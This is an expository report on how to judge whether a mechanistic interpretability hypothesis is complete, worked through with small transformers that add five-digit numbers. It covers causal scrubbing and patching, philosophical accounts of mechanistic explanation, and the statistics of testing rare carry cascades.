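# How to judge whether an interpretability hypothesis is complete: matching outputs and matching the constraints on the mechanism

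## What an interpretability hypothesis is, and the adding network used as the example

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training produces a large collection of numbers, the network's weights, but no description of the algorithm they carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering that algorithm to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The result is an interpretability hypothesis, which consists of a proposed algorithm and a mapping from its steps to the parts of the network that run them.

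The mapping matters because an algorithm can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. Suppose a network adds two whole numbers and never makes a mistake. The method children learn at school, which starts from the units and carries the one, predicts every digit of the network's output, but so does any other correct method of addition. These methods compute different intermediate values in different orders, so they cannot all describe the network, and no number of input-output examples can distinguish between them.

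Trained networks do differ in this way. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found small adding networks whose first layer mostly sums digits in the same place, and whose second layer determines where a carry is needed and then adds it. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) describe adders that start computing the carries before the whole question has been input, a few steps before the first answer digit is due. This report uses one of these adders, which adds five-digit numbers, as its running example.

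Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that it is often easy to devise a simple algorithm for a task, but much harder to tell whether that algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a particular network or a "just-so" story with no connection to anything inside it. They take the idea of an algorithmic level of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. This level lies between input-output behavior and low-level detail, which for a network means its individual weights and activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer).

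*Causal Scrubbing*, a procedure for testing hypotheses developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, uses a stricter definition. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the proposed algorithm, and a function that maps each node of the algorithm to its own node in the network. Wherever one step of the algorithm feeds another, the matching network nodes must also be connected. The hypothesis treats any network node without a counterpart in the algorithm as unimportant to the behaviour being explained, so a hypothesis that omits a node the behaviour depends on is wrong, not just unfinished.

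### The parts of a transformer

The adders are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. For the adders, each digit is a token, and so are the plus and equals signs. Each token has a position, numbered from P0. The network converts each token to a vector (a list of numbers), which is the initial value of the residual stream at that position. Each later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage et al.).

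Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). A head copies information from the stream at some positions into the stream at another, and its attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much it copies from each position. The MLP is a small network that transforms the stream at each position without access to the others, so a head must bring together two digits at different positions before the network can add them. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at each position into a prediction of the next token.

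The network predicts from left to right, so a head can take information only from its own position and earlier ones. For example, nothing that happens at P8 can depend on the token at P9. The order of the layers also limits what a head can use. When the heads in the first layer (layer 0) run, the stream holds only the converted tokens. Whatever layer 0 computes at one position can reach another position only through a head in layer 1 or above. Pseudocode does not show these limits, and it is quite easy to write a sensible series of steps that the network could not follow in that order.

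Quirke and colleagues define a node as the computation of one attention head or one MLP layer at one token position. For example, P10.L0.H1 is head 1 of layer 0 at position 10, and P10.L0.MLP is the MLP layer that follows it. Their five-digit adder has two layers, each with three heads and an MLP, which makes 144 nodes across the 18 positions of a question and its answer. They found that the network uses 36 of these nodes, 21 for attention heads and 15 for MLP layers. A circuit is the set of nodes that carries out a task, and sometimes the term also includes the connections between them.

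Researchers find out what a node does by replacing its output and seeing how the network's answers change. In an ablation, they replace the output with an uninformative value. This may be zero, the node's average output over many inputs, or its output on a random input; Quirke and colleagues used an average. In activation patching, researchers replace the node's output with its output on a different input that they choose. Suppose they run the adder on 555+445, whose answer is 1000, and store the output of one head. They then run it on 555+444, whose answer is 999, and replace that head's output with the stored one. If the thousands digit changes from 0 to 1, the head's output evidently contains information about the carry.

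The terminology for patching is not settled. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" among its other names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one type of ablation, but notes that "ablation" usually suggests deleting a value and "patching" suggests editing it. This distinction is worth keeping because deleting a node's information can show that the network needs the node, while replacing it with different information of a known kind can also show what the node's output represents.

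### Five-digit addition, highest digit first

The question consists of the tokens D4 to D0, a plus sign, D'4 to D'0 and an equals sign. The answer is A5 to A0. The numbering follows place value, so D0 and D'0 are the units digits, and D2 and D'2 are the hundreds digits. In 12345+67890=080235, D4 is 1, D'4 is 6 and A5 is 0. The first number occupies positions P0 to P4, the second P6 to P10, and the equals sign P11. The network has to produce A5 at P11, one position after it receives the last digit of the question.

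People add from the units upwards because carries travel in that direction, but the adder has to write its answer starting with the highest digit. The questions in 55555+44445=100000 and 55555+44444=099999 differ in only one token, the last digit before the equals sign, yet the answers differ in all six digits, including the first one the adder must write. The first sum contains a carry cascade, which is a carry that passes through one or more pairs of digits that sum to 9.

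Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied an earlier adder of the same family that had only one layer. It could do 45+55=100, where the carry passes through one pair, but was unreliable on 445+555=1000, where it passes through two. According to the paper, the network computed a typical answer digit from its own pair and the two pairs below, which is too few for a long cascade. The two-layer adder answered a million test questions without an error.

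The notation for all this describes each pair of digits by its sum. Write s for D<sub>n</sub> + D'<sub>n</sub>, which can be anything from 0 to 18. Then:

- SA<sub>n</sub> is s modulo 10, the digit the pair would give if no carry came in.
- SC<sub>n</sub> is 1 if s is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.
- SS<sub>n</sub> is 1 if s is exactly 9, and 0 otherwise.
- ST<sub>n</sub> is 1 if s is 10 or more, 0 if s is 8 or less, and U (undecided) if s is 9.

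These are the names in the 2026 version of the paper by Quirke and colleagues; older versions use BA, MC and US for SA, SC and SS.

ST, the least familiar of the four, sorts the 19 possible sums of a digit pair into the three cases that matter for carrying. A pair that sums to 10 or more always sends a carry to the next column. A pair that sums to 8 or less never does, because an incoming carry raises it to at most 9. A pair that sums to 9 sends a carry exactly when it receives one. SC alone cannot distinguish the last two cases, because it is 0 for a sum of 3 and also for a sum of 9.

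The function TriAdd combines two such values, the higher pair's first:

TriAdd(x, y) = x if x is 0 or 1, and y if x is U.

Repeated down to the units, it gives the resolved carry SV, which is always 0 or 1. For the units pair SV<sub>0</sub> equals SC<sub>0</sub>, because no lower pair exists and a sum of 9 there means no carry. For the others, SV<sub>n</sub> = TriAdd(ST<sub>n</sub>, SV<sub>n−1</sub>). The answer digits follow:

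- A<sub>0</sub> = SA<sub>0</sub>
- A<sub>n</sub> = (SA<sub>n</sub> + SV<sub>n−1</sub>) mod 10, for n from 1 to 4
- A<sub>5</sub> = SV<sub>4</sub>

TriAdd is associative, so TriAdd(TriAdd(a, b), c) always equals TriAdd(a, TriAdd(b, c)). If a is 0 or 1, both expressions equal a, and if a is U, both equal TriAdd(b, c). This suits a network working from left to right, because an algorithm can combine the high pairs as soon as they arrive instead of waiting for the units. If the result is still undetermined, the algorithm can hold it as U and settle it when the low pairs arrive.

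Here is 555+445 by hand, with the zeros that fill it out to five digits.

| n | Pair | SA | SC | SS | ST | SV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0+0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A4 = 0 + SV<sub>3</sub> = 0 |
| 3 | 0+0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A3 = 0 + SV<sub>2</sub> = 1 |
| 2 | 5+4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | U | 1 | A2 = (9 + SV<sub>1</sub>) mod 10 = 0 |
| 1 | 5+4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | U | 1 | A1 = (9 + SV<sub>0</sub>) mod 10 = 0 |
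| 0 | 5+5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A0 = 0 |

A5 is SV<sub>4</sub>, which is 0, and the answer reads 001000. The units pair produces a carry, and the tens and hundreds pairs are both undecided, so they pass it on to the thousands digit, A3. The rule that Quirke and Barez found in the one-layer network adds a carry to a digit if the pair below sums to 10 or more, or if that pair sums to 9 and the next one down sums to 10 or more. Neither condition holds for A3, because the two pairs below it both sum to 9, so the rule adds no carry there. Applying the rule by hand to 555+445 gives 000000.

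TriAdd also supplies a small example of two descriptions that give the same outputs. In an early version of the paper by Quirke and colleagues, the function's table gave the undecided value, U, when the higher pair sums to 8 or less and a carry arrives from below. They remarked that "no carry" would work as well, and a later version uses it. Either entry does work in their algorithm, where the result of one TriAdd enters the next only as the lower pair's value. U and "no carry" then lead to the same answer digits, because the final step counts both as no carry. If the high pairs were combined first, the early table would fail, since a carry from further down could turn that U into a 1. Even where the outputs agree, a node that ran the early table would hold a different value from a node that ran the later one on questions where this case arises.

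### What a complete hypothesis has to get right

Judging whether a hypothesis about the adder is complete comes down to three questions:

1. Does the algorithm match the network's output on every question, at every answer digit?
2. Does it respect the dependencies that ablation reveals between nodes and answer digits?
3. Can the parts of the network compute what the hypothesis assigns to them, and do they?

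A hypothesis matches outputs when it gives the same answers as the network, even where those answers are arithmetically wrong. The one-layer adder gets cascades wrong, so a good hypothesis about it must get them wrong too, and the hypothesis that it adds perfectly is false. Geiger and colleagues use a more demanding test that includes output match as a special case. They swap internal values between inputs, in both the network and the algorithm, and count how often the two still give the same output. If every swapped value comes from the input already being run, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary output accuracy.

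Checking dependencies requires the mapping. If ablating a node makes A3 wrong but leaves A2 correct, that is evidence against any algorithm in which A2 needs that node's result, even if the algorithm adds correctly. Several algorithms may still fit this result, because knowing which digits depend on a node is not enough to determine what the node computes for them.

A node can do its assigned step only if the digits it needs have arrived and any earlier result it uses has a route to it. The network must also have enough nodes for the whole calculation, and a long formula may need more than are available before A5 is due. Experiments are then needed to test whether the node actually does the step. Quirke and colleagues wrote two algorithms for the two-layer adder that give every answer digit correctly, but abandoned both because they did not fit the network's nodes well, and later accepted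 a third.

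## Writing the hypothesis so that every part can be checked

A general idea of how the network works is too vague to check. Before testing starts, researchers need to write down the inputs the hypothesis covers, the behaviour they are measuring, the steps of the algorithm, the node assigned to each step, and what should happen to the output when they disturb that node.

The inputs and the measurement together define the task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) gives the example of indirect object identification. A language model is given a text in which John and Mary went to a store and John gave a drink to somebody, and it has to predict the name "Mary". The measurement is how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John" as the next word. For the five-digit adder, the inputs are all ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and the natural measurement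 is all six digits of the answer.

A hypothesis can pass on one measurement and fail on another. Redwood Research treats the behaviour to be explained as the average of some quantity over a distribution of inputs. In most of its examples this quantity is the loss, a measure of prediction error that training reduces. Long carry cascades are rare in random questions, so a hypothesis that ignored them would do well on the adder's average loss but give wrong digits whenever one occurred.

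The adder's steps are the equations for SA, ST, SV and the answer digits. Assigning these equations to nodes turns them into a claim about a particular network, and the predicted effects make that claim testable.

### A complete entry for one node

Quirke and colleagues wrote their claims about nodes in a declarative format. For each step of the algorithm, they listed the properties a node performing it should have, then searched the network for nodes with those properties. The list includes the question digits the node reads, the answer digit it affects, the difficulty class of the questions that need it, what its outputs should look like, and an ablation test specific to the step.

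The difficulty classes start at S0 and reflect how many consecutive digits a carry travels through, so S0 questions have no carries. To examine outputs, Quirke and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. With PCA, researchers can plot a head's outputs for many questions in two dimensions and see whether they form clusters. A head that computes ST should produce three clusters, for carry, no carry and undecided.

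P15.L0.H1 is a convenient example because its task is small. At P15, the network has received the whole question and is computing A1, the tens digit of the answer, which depends on whether adding the units digits produces a carry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | P15.L0.H1 |
| Question digits read | D0 and D'0 |
| Step | SC<sub>0</sub>: 1 if D0 + D'0 is 10 or more, otherwise 0 |
| Where the result goes | The MLP layers at P15, which compute A1 = (SA<sub>1</sub> + SC<sub>0</sub>) mod 10 |
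| Answer digit affected | A1 only |
| Simplest difficulty class that needs it | S1 |
| Expected outputs | Two clusters, one for each value of SC<sub>0</sub> |
| Predicted effect of ablation | A1 is sometimes wrong by 1, and the other digits stay correct |
| Predicted effect of patching | On 12345+67890=080235, inserting the head's output from 12345+67895 changes A1 from 3 to 4 and nothing else |
| Finding | The head responds to the sum of the units pair and changes A1 by 1 |

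The difficulty class and the worked patching example follow from the definition of SC. The remaining fields are based on Quirke and colleagues' account of this head.

Filling in every field reveals two problems that a description like "this head handles the carry" would have concealed. First, the PCA plot for this head could show either two clusters or three. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their algorithm would work with three after small changes. The head might therefore be computing ST<sub>0</sub>, with a later node treating "undecided" as "no carry". Second, in their table of findings, the head responds when the units sum to more than 10, but SC<sub>0</sub> is also 1 when they sum to exactly 10. This is probably loose wording, since the adder gets such questions right, but filling in the entry makes 5+5 an obvious case to test.

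Quirke and colleagues also separate observations from interpretations. For each network they publish one file of "behaviors", such as the fact that a certain head attends to D3 and D'3, and another of "features", such as the interpretation that this head computes SC<sub>3</sub>. Another researcher can then reject the interpretation and keep the observation.

A hypothesis about the whole algorithm lists the steps the algorithm requires and the relationships between them. For example, the network must compute ST for every digit pair early enough to produce the first answer digit. The list does not depend on the number of digits, so Quirke and colleagues could check it against seven more two-layer adders, for numbers of five, six and ten digits. They found the required steps in all seven. They say the format still needs refinement and a calibrated way to express how certain each label is.

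### How much detail to include

Two people can agree on an algorithm and still write hypotheses at different levels of detail. Redwood Research describes two hypotheses with the same input-output mapping, one that treats the computation as a single node and one that divides it among three. In general, a more specific hypothesis can be tested in more ways because it permits more swaps. A permitted swap replaces an internal value with one from another input, and should leave the result unchanged if the hypothesis is right.

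In the adder, heads H0 and H2 at P15 together compute SA<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the tens pair modulo 10. Suppose, for illustration, that one head supplies D1 and the other supplies D'1, and that the tens pair is 6+7, so SA<sub>1</sub> is 3. A researcher replaces the outputs of both heads with their outputs on a question where the tens pair is 5+8. The sum is still 13 and A1 stays the same, so the hypothesis that the two heads together compute SA<sub>1</sub> passes.

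A more detailed hypothesis might be that each head holds a full copy of SA<sub>1</sub>. This permits the researcher to replace the output of one head and leave the other alone. The network would then add 5 and 7, SA<sub>1</sub> would come out as 2, and the detailed hypothesis would fail. The vaguer hypothesis is true in this example, but it would also have passed if each head had held a full copy, so its success doesn't help the researcher decide between the two arrangements.

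Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, borrow the term "severe test" from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis has passed a severe test if it agrees with the data and would probably not have done so well had it been false. Very vague hypotheses rarely face such a test. In the extreme case, someone could replace the whole algorithm with a lookup table of the network's own answers, which would match every output and explain nothing. Redwood Research concedes that causal scrubbing does not rule out such replacements, because it checks only whether an interpretation is faithful. Redwood prefers more specific explanations, other things being equal, but does not try to define specificity.

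Kästner and Crook's example of a severe test comes from Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's group hypothesized how a circuit spanning five layers detects curves. One of the researchers used the hypothesis to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and this detector responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but the group could describe its algorithm in a few English sentences, so a hypothesis can be short and still specific enough to build from.

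### Gaps, and the words that hide them

The philosopher Carl Craver developed a vocabulary for incomplete explanations, mainly with neuroscience in mind. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* puts descriptions of mechanisms on a continuum. It runs from the mechanism sketch, which describes some of the parts and activities but has gaps, to the ideally complete description, which includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon.

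Gaps do little harm if readers can see them. Quirke and Barez put "??" on their map of a retrained one-layer adder to mark the nodes whose purpose their automated search had not identified, so readers can see where the work is unfinished. Craver is more worried about filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can stand for an activity that nobody has identified. People who forget that such a word is a placeholder have only an illusion of understanding. If a report says only "This head represents the carry", readers can't tell whether the sentence summarizes an entry like the one above or is all that anyone knows.

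The first algorithm that Quirke and colleagues proposed for the two-layer adder had a gap of this sort. It needed the network to identify digit pairs that sum to exactly 9 (SS), and they wrote that the network did so "somehow". No experiment on a single node could count against that claim, because the step might always be happening somewhere else. In their third algorithm, ST identifies these pairs instead, and they assigned its steps to specific nodes: ST<sub>2</sub> to P8.L0.H1 and ST<sub>1</sub> to P9.L0.H1, each together with the MLP layer that follows. If ablating P9.L0.H1 had made no difference, or if its outputs had shown no sign of three clusters, they would have had a reason to doubt the assignment of ST<sub>1</sub>.

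Some vagueness remains even there. Ablation showed that the network needs both the head and the MLP layer at P9, but Quirke and colleagues had no tool for examining an MLP layer's outputs as they could examine a head's with PCA. They therefore credited ST<sub>1</sub> to the two nodes jointly. They also said they could not tell whether the MLP layer at P10 produces two possible values or three.

### How a mechanism could work and how it does work

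A hypothesis without gaps may still describe the wrong mechanism. Craver points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. In Craver's terms, a how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, whether or not they exist, while a how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. How-plausibly models fall in between and fit what researchers already know about the parts to varying degrees.

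On this scale, a program that adds correctly is only a how-possibly model of the adder. Quirke and colleagues wrote their third algorithm in Python and ran a million additions without an error, which showed that the arithmetic works. The algorithm became more plausible when they fitted it to the nodes identified by ablation. Experiments on what those nodes compute are needed before it can be called a how-actually model.

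Craver gives a practical reason for the distinction. A model that only reproduces outputs can predict what a system will do under familiar conditions, but a model of the mechanism can also predict what will happen when something inside the system changes. The school method of addition and the third algorithm differ only in what they predict will happen when a researcher replaces one head's output, so the hypothesis should include these predicted effects from the start.

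Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, formalized this requirement as model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, quote its two parts: the variables in a model must correspond to identifiable components, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. In the entry for P15.L0.H1, the variable SC<sub>0</sub> corresponds to the head's output. The equation for A1 contains SC<sub>0</sub>, so changing that output should change what the MLP layers at P15 produce. If it did not, this dependency would fail the second part of the requirement, even though the variable met the first. Causal abstraction gives the same idea an exact mathematical form.

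Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply the requirement. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, observes that the 2011 wording seems to require a counterpart for every component of the model, which would rule out dummy variables and parameters with no interpretation. Kaplan, in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, gives a more lenient version, in which a computational model explains a phenomenon "to the extent that" it describes the mechanism responsible. The lenient version fairly credits partial progress, but the strict one is more useful for judging completeness, at least for the steps of the algorithm, because a step with no corresponding node is a gap the test should find.

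### What a hypothesis may leave out

A deeper objection is that good explanations often work by omitting the mechanism. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2015) argues that one mathematical model in neuroscience is explanatory without meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Ross classes it as a minimal model, the philosopher Robert Batterman's term for a model that explains why systems with different details behave alike. Listing the details of one of those systems would add nothing to such an explanation and could obscure it.

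The adders partly support the objection. Quirke and colleagues found the same algorithm across their accurate networks, but different heads carried out a given step in different networks. To explain why all of these networks can handle carry cascades, we hardly need to know that one of them computes SC<sub>0</sub> in P15.L0.H1. But a hypothesis about how that network produces its tens digit is incomplete if it omits this head.

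Craver accepts that an ideally complete description would usually contain too much for anyone to remember or use, and that the question determines which details are relevant. But he argues that once the question is fixed, whether a detail is relevant is an objective matter. A hypothesis can therefore be complete relative to a stated scope, meaning the inputs, the outputs and the size of the parts it deals with. If its smallest parts are nodes, it has to account for every node the network uses on the stated inputs, but not for how a head's individual weights produce its attention pattern.

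Researchers have to settle the scope of a hypothesis before testing it, or they can narrow the scope to exclude the cases where it fails. For example, the one-layer adder's carry rule fails on long cascades. Someone could still propose it as a hypothesis about the two-layer adder and restrict it to questions in which no carry passes through more than one pair summing to 9. It would then match every answer digit. The hypothesis is legitimate for those easier questions, but it leaves out the cases that the second layer was added to handle.

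A complete entry can become incomplete when the scope widens, even if the network stays the same. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained adder into larger networks and trained these on both addition and subtraction. In one of them, 48 nodes came from the adder. After training, the network used 42 of these for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for subtractions with a negative answer, so it used many of them for more than one of these kinds of question. A node that had computed only SA typically also learned to compute the difference between the two digits, in one form for positive answers and another for negative ones. For such a node, "computes SA" is a complete entry if the scope is addition alone, but it covers only one of the node's three functions if the scope includes both kinds of subtraction.

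## Checking the outputs: every digit and every rare case

Comparing the algorithm's answers with the network's is the easiest test of a hypothesis, because it needs no access to the inside of the network. If the two reliably disagree on even one question within the stated scope, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on which questions the researcher asked.

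For the adder, a researcher should score the six answer digits separately, sort the questions by the longest carry cascade they contain, and generate extra questions for the classes that random sampling would miss. Finally, the researcher should compare the algorithm's answers with the network's, including the wrong ones.

### Which answers to compare

A test of the hypothesis has to compare the proposed algorithm's outputs with the network's. Measuring the network's accuracy, or running the algorithm as a program and checking its answers, only compares one of them with the correct sums.

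Running the proposed algorithm on a million sums without an error shows that the algorithm adds, but it is no evidence about the network, which takes no part in the run. For the algorithm built on TriAdd, a short proof is better evidence that it adds correctly. SV<sub>0</sub> is the carry out of the units pair by definition. Suppose SV<sub>n−1</sub> is the true carry into pair n. That pair produces a carry exactly when its own sum is 10 or more, or its sum is 9 and a carry comes in. TriAdd returns 1 in exactly these cases, so SV<sub>n</sub> is also correct. By induction, this holds for numbers of any length. Given the proof, a test run can only catch mistakes in the program that implements the algorithm.

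If the proposed algorithm and the network both always give the correct sum, their outputs match, but the school method matches the network just as well. Reproducing a network's particular wrong answers is a harder test, because a sum has one right answer and many wrong ones. The two-layer adder made no mistakes in a million questions, so its answers are little help in identifying its algorithm.

### A score for each digit

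Quirke and Barez measured the one-layer adder's loss on each answer digit at the end of training. The average was 0.010, but the tens digit, A1, had a loss of 0.046 and accounted for more than three quarters of the total. None of the other five digits had a loss above 0.008. No cascade can affect A1, because the only carry into the tens column comes straight from the units. The weakness on A1 is visible only when the loss is scored by digit, but scoring by digit would not have led anyone to the network's trouble with cascades.

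Checking each digit separately also shows whether the hypothesis covers all of them. Quirke and Barez's pseudocode for the one-layer adder loops over the digit pairs of the question, so for five-digit numbers it returns A4 to A0 but not A5. Padding both numbers with a leading zero fixes the arithmetic, but then the pseudocode implies that the network computes A5 by the same method as the middle digits. Quirke and Barez suspected instead that the network had a better method for A5 and A4. They had not worked out the details of that method, so their hypothesis was incomplete for two of the six outputs.

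The network takes its earlier answer digits as input when it predicts the next one, so researchers also have to choose what happens after a wrong digit. They can let the network continue from its mistake, which is what a user would see, or supply the correct digit so that one error doesn't cause others. Supplying the correct digit allows a cleaner comparison with an algorithm that computes every digit from the question alone.

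### Sorting the questions by cascade

Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to exactly 9. If all questions are equally likely, these probabilities determine how often each length of cascade occurs. A full cascade in five-digit addition needs a carry from the units pair and a sum of 9 in each of the four pairs above it, so its probability is 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.45, or 0.0045%. (The 2024 version of the paper by Quirke and colleagues gives 0.002%.)

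| Longest cascade in the question | Example | Expected number in a million random questions |
|---|---|---|
| No carry at all | 11111+22222=033333 | 50,328 |
| Carries, but none through a pair summing to 9 | 00005+00005=000010 | 775,747 |
| Through one pair | 00045+00055=000100 | 160,425 |
| Through two pairs | 00445+00555=001000 | 12,600 |
| Through three pairs | 04445+05555=010000 | 855 |
| Through four pairs | 44445+55555=100000 | 45 |

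Coarser classes can hide a failure. Quirke and Barez first sorted questions into those with no carries, those with ordinary carries, and those where a carry reaches a pair of digits that sum to 9. The last class included both 45+55, which the network could do, and 445+555, which it could not do reliably. That class had the lowest final loss of the three, under 0.001, though they warned that figures at this level of detail were not very informative. The failure became visible when they separated simple cases from cascading ones.

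The classes S0 to S5 in the later paper need care for a different reason, which is that their listed frequencies don't match their description. Quirke and colleagues describe the classes as cascade lengths, and their example for S5 is 11111+88889, a full cascade. But the frequencies they list, from about 5% for S0 to about 2% for S5, are the probabilities that exactly zero to five of the digit pairs sum to 10 or more. In 11111+88889, only the units pair does. For ten-digit addition, they list a frequency of about 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for the hardest class. This is 0.45<sup>10</sup>, the chance that all ten pairs sum to 10 or more. The chance of a full ten-digit cascade is 0.1<sup>9</sup> × 0.45, or 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, several hundred thousand times smaller. A researcher who relied on the listed frequency would expect around 300 full cascades in a million random questions, but would almost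 certainly get none.

Each cascade also needs a near miss, such as 55555+44444=099999, which has the run of 9s but no carry. A network that carried at every run of 9s would pass every cascade test but fail the near misses. In five-digit addition, a million questions have four upper pairs that all sum to 9. The units pair produces a carry in 450,000 of them and no carry in the other 550,000. A test no larger than the one Quirke and colleagues ran could therefore include every full cascade and every near miss.

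### What a million correct answers can rule out

Suppose a network's true failure rate is p. The chance that it answers N random questions without an error is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−Np</sup> when p is small. With N at one million and p at 3.7 in a million, that chance is about 2.5%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so a million questions with no failures gives an upper limit of about 3.7 failures per million. (A one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% at one end, is 3.0.)

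This limit applies to the failure rate over all questions, and the rate for a rare class can be much higher. A million random five-digit questions should include about 45 full cascades. If the network gets all 45 right, the same reasoning puts the upper limit on its failure rate for full cascades at about 8%. To lower that limit to 0.01%, a researcher would need to test about 37,000 full cascades without an error.

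For ten-digit addition, a random sample of a million questions contains 0.00045 full cascades on average, so only about one such sample in 2,200 would include any. A ten-digit adder could therefore fail on every full cascade and still get a perfect score on the sample. A program can easily generate these questions by picking the units pair from the 45 that sum to 10 or more, and each of the other nine pairs from the 10 that sum to 9.

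The way researchers draw their test questions therefore matters. Quirke and colleagues added extra rare cases to the training data and hand-built a separate validation set, kept out of training, to cover all the edge cases. They do not explain how they drew the million questions behind their failure counts. A sample with extra cascades would be a harder test, but its failure rate would no longer be the rate on random questions. The best practice is to report the failure rate on a random sample and a separate result for each rare class.

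A lenient pass mark can hide failures on even fairly common cascades. In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos ran a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 unseen sums. If the sums are uniformly random, an entry that fails whenever a carry passes through three or more pairs of digits summing to 9 would get about 31 of the 10,000 wrong and still qualify, with a score of roughly 99.7%. That is fine for a contest about size, but a hypothesis that left out these cascades would look nearly perfect on the same test.

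### A failure predicted from the mechanism

Output testing can check whether a hypothesis predicts a network's mistakes. Quirke and Barez predicted from the short reach of the one-layer adder's algorithm that it would have high loss on a rare kind of question, such as 445+555, and confirmed this by experiment. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because someone who assumed that the network simply adds would have had no reason to expect errors on these questions in particular.

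The carry rule predicts the exact wrong answer as well as high loss. On 55555+44445, whose answer is 100000, the rule gives 099000. The carry reaches the hundreds column and stops, so the last three digits are right and the first three are wrong. A network that answered 099900 would also have failed on this cascade, but its mistake would contradict the rule. Comparing wrong answers with the rule's digit by digit is therefore a stricter test than checking that errors occur where the rule predicts them.

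The number of failures gives a rougher check. Applied to all six digits, the rule fails on exactly the questions whose cascade passes through two or more pairs, which should be 13,500 in a million random questions. When Quirke and colleagues later tested a one-layer adder, they counted 12,621 failures. This is close enough to suggest that their test questions were roughly uniform, since a sample with many extra cascades would have produced far more failures. But the shortfall is several times larger than chance would explain, so perhaps the network gets some cascades right. That would fit the suspicion that it has a better method for A5 and A4.

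The total cannot settle that, because very different patterns of failure can add up to the same number. For example, a network that failed on every cascade through exactly two pairs but handled all the longer ones would make an expected 12,600 errors, almost exactly the observed count. Such a network would be very strange, but sorting the failures by class would show whether this is one.

Language models can fail in a similarly predictable way. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that a model writing a sum from left to right looks only one digit ahead for a carry. Tests on four models used specially selected questions and measured accuracy separately for each digit. The errors occurred exactly where looking one digit ahead isn't enough to handle a cascade of carries.

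### The "known-good" standard

In 2024 Quirke and colleagues proposed a standard, "known-good", for trusting a network with a task. Researchers must understand the algorithm and the circuits that carry it out, and they must have identified and tested all possible edge cases. The network must also be 99.9999% accurate, or wrong at most once in a million answers.

A million questions without an error are not enough to establish the accuracy condition, because the failure rate could still be as high as 3.7 per million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one per million would take about 3.7 million questions without an error. One of the six-digit adders in the 2024 paper made two errors in a million questions, one more than the definition allows, although Quirke and colleagues class all their two-layer adders as known-good.

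The edge-case condition partly makes up for this by making researchers test cases that random samples tend to miss. But it requires them to test all edge cases, and although the mathematics of addition provides a list of hard cases, a particular network may have others. Quirke and colleagues found a possible example in their networks that also subtract. These networks used the first digit of the question as a clue to the sign of the answer, because a number starting with 8 or 9 is probably the larger of the two. The clue is wrong for 80000−90000, which involves no long chain of borrowing and would not appear on a list based on the arithmetic alone. Researchers may need to know something about the mechanism before they can write a full list of output tests for it.

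### Perfect agreement from different circuits

In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested how much output comparisons can establish under very favourable conditions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, a function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The network was small enough that they could list and check every subcircuit, meaning every choice of which neurons and connections to keep, so there was no risk of missing the right one.

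XOR has only four inputs, and several subcircuits gave the right answer on all of them, much as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had reported for other small networks. Many of these subcircuits did not contain one another, so they were not just one circuit with different unneeded connections added. Choosing the smallest did not single one out either, because subcircuits with the same number of connections could be wired differently.

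The researchers then compared logits, the raw scores behind the answers. In this network a positive logit counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, so two circuits can give the same answers even when their logits are far apart. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs, every subcircuit began to disagree with the network, but the two best, subcircuits 34 and 44, remained hard to tell apart. On the input (0, 0), subcircuit 44's logits seemed to follow the network's more closely, but subcircuit 34 matched more of the network's 0-or-1 answers. Testing inputs well outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), did not show which subcircuit was better.

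That network had been trained with noisy inputs. When the researchers trained another with almost no noise, the subcircuits differed more, but the tests ranked them inconsistently. Subcircuit 44 was more robust to noise than subcircuit 47 but did worse outside the training range. On some noisy inputs, a subcircuit computed XOR more accurately than the whole network. This counts against the subcircuit as an explanation of the network, because an explanation should reproduce the network's errors.

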